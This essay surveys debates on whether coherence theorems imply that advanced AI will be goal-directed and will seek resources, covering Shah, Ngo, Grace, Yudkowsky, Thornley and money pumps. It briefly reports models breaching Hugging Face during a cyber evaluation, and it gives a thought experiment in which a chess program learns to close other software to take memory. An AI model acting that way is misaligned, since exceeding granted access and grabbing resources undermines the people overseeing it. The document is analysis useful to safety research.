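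Shah later imagined a world without chance, where von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. An AI that could predict such a world perfectly would presumably be no less dangerous, but hardly anyone would try to derive that danger from the transitivity of its preferences alone.

One commenter thought that even the robot might be a threat, since it could seize resources to make sure that it was able to go on twitching. That depends on which utility function it has. If every twitch is worth 1, the robot should skip one to repair a fault that would cost it a thousand. Another commenter proposed making each twitch worth a third as much as the one before. All the future twitches together are then worth

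1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

of the present one, so the robot should never give up a twitch to protect later ones. Until something threatens the robot, its behaviour fits both functions equally well. They give opposite predictions about what it will do when something does. Shah's own robot computes neither of them. It could be a motor wired to a random number generator, and if it breaks, it just stops.

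Shah didn't think anyone would build such a machine for serious work. He expected people to want goal-directed systems, and he thought an agent that explicitly computes a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. But these are claims about people and engineering, and they don't follow from the theorems.

### Which differences count as outcomes

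In February 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined what "consistent" could mean for an agent that acts over time. He considered a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If her preferences are about where she is, they are circular and have cost her $150, but if they are about whole histories, she may have wanted to make the round trip.

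Ngo thought that neither reading gives a usable prediction. If preferences are over histories, any behaviour is consistent. Preferences over momentary states of the world are more restrictive, but they exclude some sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and no snapshot of the world would show whether she had succeeded. Strictly speaking, the traveller also doesn't return to the same state, since she is now older and remembers the trip. Ngo concluded that it would be better to replace formal consistency as a predictor of behaviour with Shah's looser idea of goal-directedness.

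Wei Dai, another participant, proposed a fix. Evolution, a company or a training process can favour one kind of agent over another only if it responds to some difference between them. So we could treat two histories as the same outcome when no such process is likely to tell them apart. If a robot twitches at random, no such process is likely to respond to the order of the twitches. All the orders would then be the same outcome, and no utility function over outcomes would favour the one the robot actually follows. A history in which the traveller loses $150 would still be a different outcome from one in which he keeps it.

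This answers the charge that the argument is empty, because some behaviour now fails the test. But somebody has to say which differences count. Ngo replied that if the argument depends on facts about which goals to expect, talking about coherence doesn't help much. Dai showed that the claim can have content, but Ngo was right that the content comes from those facts.

### Kosoy's review

About a year after Shah's post, when LessWrong asked its users to review the best posts of 2018, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Shah's main point but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever denied it. She took Yudkowsky to be arguing that *if* an agent has goals, then expected utility is the right way to model it. Yudkowsky's examples support this reading. In the hospital case, he explicitly assumes that the administrator wants to save lives and cares about nothing else.

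Shah accepted that version. He said the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, but many readers had come away believing they show that advanced AI will have goals. Kosoy also made a large concession in the defence, granting that even for goal-directed agents, "maximises expected utility" means little until we put limits on the utility function.

The two still disagreed about whether a system that can plan will also have goals. Shah offered Google Maps as a program that plans well without trying to gain resources. Kosoy replied that it works only inside a map people gave it, and that an agent that builds its own detailed model of the world will find that resources help with almost any plan. That seems right, but an agent can know that resources would help without trying to get them. Kosoy answered that if people carry out plans they don't understand, it hardly matters that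 they, rather than the machine, take the final step.

### Grace on pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace objected in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Shah's reply is about what is logically possible, while forecasts are about what is likely. A consideration can make some behaviour more probable without ruling any out.

Grace also objected that an observer may be able to find a utility function for an agent that is in conflict with itself. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving now, but we expect the second to leave once the couple settles the argument.

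A program could do something similar. Suppose an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The membership now costs $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, but the owner can't attend the classes or use the gym during the day. A utility function over histories can give this sequence the top score. But if the program acts on a preference for better memberships and more money, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a competitor without the flaw would do better.

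Grace then argued that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. Someone who is indifferent to exchanging a red ball for any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen could give fifteen for one and then trade it back for ten. If she corrects this, she will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. She is much less likely to come to want that exact series of bad trades for its own sake.

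Shah replied that the argument works if we assume the agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this already assumes some goal-directedness. Grace allowed that the pressure probably disappears when an agent has no goals, and Shah agreed that its strength in other cases is unclear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), published two weeks after Grace's essay, likewise says that there is some pressure, given a minimal amount of goal-directedness to begin with.

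Ngo was less satisfied because he thought the debate lacked an account of what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser, and that a probabilistic argument couldn't make up for that. The parked cars show that there can be more to an agent than its present behaviour, but not which parts of a program count as its preferences.

### Whether training removes odd preferences

Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post in the second half of 2026. He wrote that Shah's objection "seems to completely miss how the actual argument works". He argued that almost any training process that scores later results will mark down a program that runs in circles, and that evolution does the same to animals. A program might in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. His example of the result was the July 2026 incident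 that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports. He argued that models with arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too disorganised to break in.

In the fruit example, suppose a training process scores a program by the money it has at the end. A program that makes all three trades finishes with seven cents, while one that refuses them finishes with ten cents and the same apple, so training will favour refusal. Training does not discourage habits that cost nothing. If the swaps were free and quick, for example, the two programs would get the same score.

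Another participant in the thread answered that the full argument needs two premises, first that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and second that such an agent, if highly capable, will do the things people fear, such as gathering resources. On this view, Shah had only pointed out that the first premise needs its own support. Training on results provides some support, and the participant expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But they also thought it important that no theorem guarantees this, because that leaves room to design AIs that care about other things too.

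Much of the disagreement was about the label "coherence arguments". A third participant objected that it is the best available name for a wide range of arguments, including the one in Yudkowsky's comment. The reply was that people have always used the term more narrowly, for the claim that agents that steer effectively towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers. On this view, a forecast of how companies will train their models is a different kind of claim.

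The same two people also argued about a make-believe stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care about their pretend money and only want the share prices to show funny numbers. One expected these pupils to pass up easy profits. The other thought they would soon run out of money, after which pupils who traded consistently would dominate the market. Both can be right, because running out of money ends the first group's influence on the market without changing what they want. A training process, however, can change the program itself.

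Yudkowsky's point is convincing for programs trained on results, as many now are. It doesn't refute Shah, who said in 2018 that such an argument would have to rest on facts about how people build agents. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* supplies the missing premise by assuming that only the state of the world at a final moment has any value. A twitching robot then gets no credit for its twitches unless the final state records them. Even so, if every final state were equally good, any behaviour would be optimal, so the agent must also prefer some final states to others.

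Training on results may also affect only some parts of an agent's conduct. One commenter under Shah's post observed that chess programs had become far better than people without trying to shut down other software to free up memory. Another described how a chess program might learn to do this without knowing that other software exists. If it searches very widely early in a game, the computer may run out of memory and close another program. The chess program can then search further and play better, so training would strengthen the habit. This was a thought experiment, but it shows that a program could acquire a habit of taking resources without wanting them.

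### Thornley on incomplete preferences

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to adopt dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

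The remaining question is whether an agent with incomplete preferences must lose out. Suppose the woman who prefers law with a raise to law without it, but has no preference between either of them and the clarinet, has an offer of law with the raise. She could swap it for a place in an orchestra, and then swap that for law without the raise. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with an option she likes less than the one she started with.

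But she doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley suggests that she refuse any option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she gives up law with the raise for the clarinet, she will then keep the clarinet rather than switch to plain law. She loses nothing by this, since she doesn't prefer plain law to the clarinet.

Thornley also argues that the rule never forces such a person to act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which choices are coming, and she can predict what she will do. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could force her to act against her preferences only if it forbade B, because B is worse than A, and left her with C, which she likes less than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, so she would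 have taken A.

Shah replied that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. Suppose that for any two situations, an agent has a fixed amount it would pay to move from the first to the second (a negative amount if it would have to be compensated). Suppose also that no round trip costs it money. Then if it would pay to go from situation 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the three moves would be a round trip that costs it money.

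Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences and implies nothing about expected utility. As Shah noted, it also assumes that the agent has an amount for every pair of situations and that these amounts don't change over time. The woman who follows Thornley's rule breaks the second assumption, because what she will accept depends on what she has turned down. Shah then granted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd. He thought that short English descriptions of theorems often leave out some assumptions, and that others had already made the point about completeness in different words.

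Another commenter on Thornley's post thought it needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of building such arguments. Refuting the claim that a theorem rules out incomplete preferences takes less than that, since one agent that has them and avoids the loss is enough. The objection is fairer against the further claim that capable AIs may well turn out to have incomplete preferences, because supporting that claim would require knowing how training affects their preferences.

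Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But the pump for completeness works only on people who don't follow a rule like Thornley's, and the pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness.

### People who decline the trades

Most people would stop trading long before a trader had taken all their money. The fruit example shows that their preferences could still be circular, and that stopping doesn't prove they have a utility function.

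Suppose the woman knows about all three offers in advance, and the trader leaves as soon as she refuses one. She can work backwards. If she accepts the banana, she will go on to pay for the apple. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her with an apple and seven cents, while refusing it would leave her with a cherry and nine cents. She prefers cherries to apples, so she will refuse the second trade. The first offer is then a choice between keeping her apple and buying a cherry for one cent, and she buys the cherry.

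She has paid one cent for a fruit she likes better, and the pump has failed. Her preferences are still circular. If she starts the next day with a cherry, she will buy a banana and stop, and if she starts the day after that with a banana, she will buy an apple and stop. No utility function over fruits fits all three purchases. (Gustafsson designed pumps that work even on people who know every trade in advance, so foresight isn't always enough.)

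Refusing a trade can also make circular preferences look orderly. If she takes the first two trades and refuses the third, her choices that day fit a ranking with bananas first, cherries second and apples last. An observer who saw only those choices would attribute to her a utility function that she doesn't have.

Losing money on a round trip also doesn't prove that someone's preferences are circular. Grace points out that an airline doesn't exploit its customers by flying them to Paris and later charging them to fly home, because they wanted to spend time there. A money pump counts against a person's preferences only if she would rather have kept her money and stayed where she was. As with Dreier's test, we can't tell whether she would without finding out what she cares about.

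People's experience also suggests that the pressure towards consistency is weak. Grace notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. One likely reason is that life seldom offers the sequence of trades that would make people lose by being inconsistent. Tversky's participants made circular choices but lost nothing, because nobody offered to sell them each gamble in turn. When mistakes cost money and people see the results, they can improve, as Cox and Grether's bidders did after five rounds of auctions. Those bidders became more consistent about a few bets, which falls far short of having one utility function for everything they do.

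Some people treat money pumps as a reason to put their values in order, even if no trader ever tries to exploit them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this as a reason for someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts to bother with ethics, and finds it unsatisfying. A person who notices that she is about to pay to get back the apple she started with can refuse that one trade without deciding how much every fruit is worth to her.
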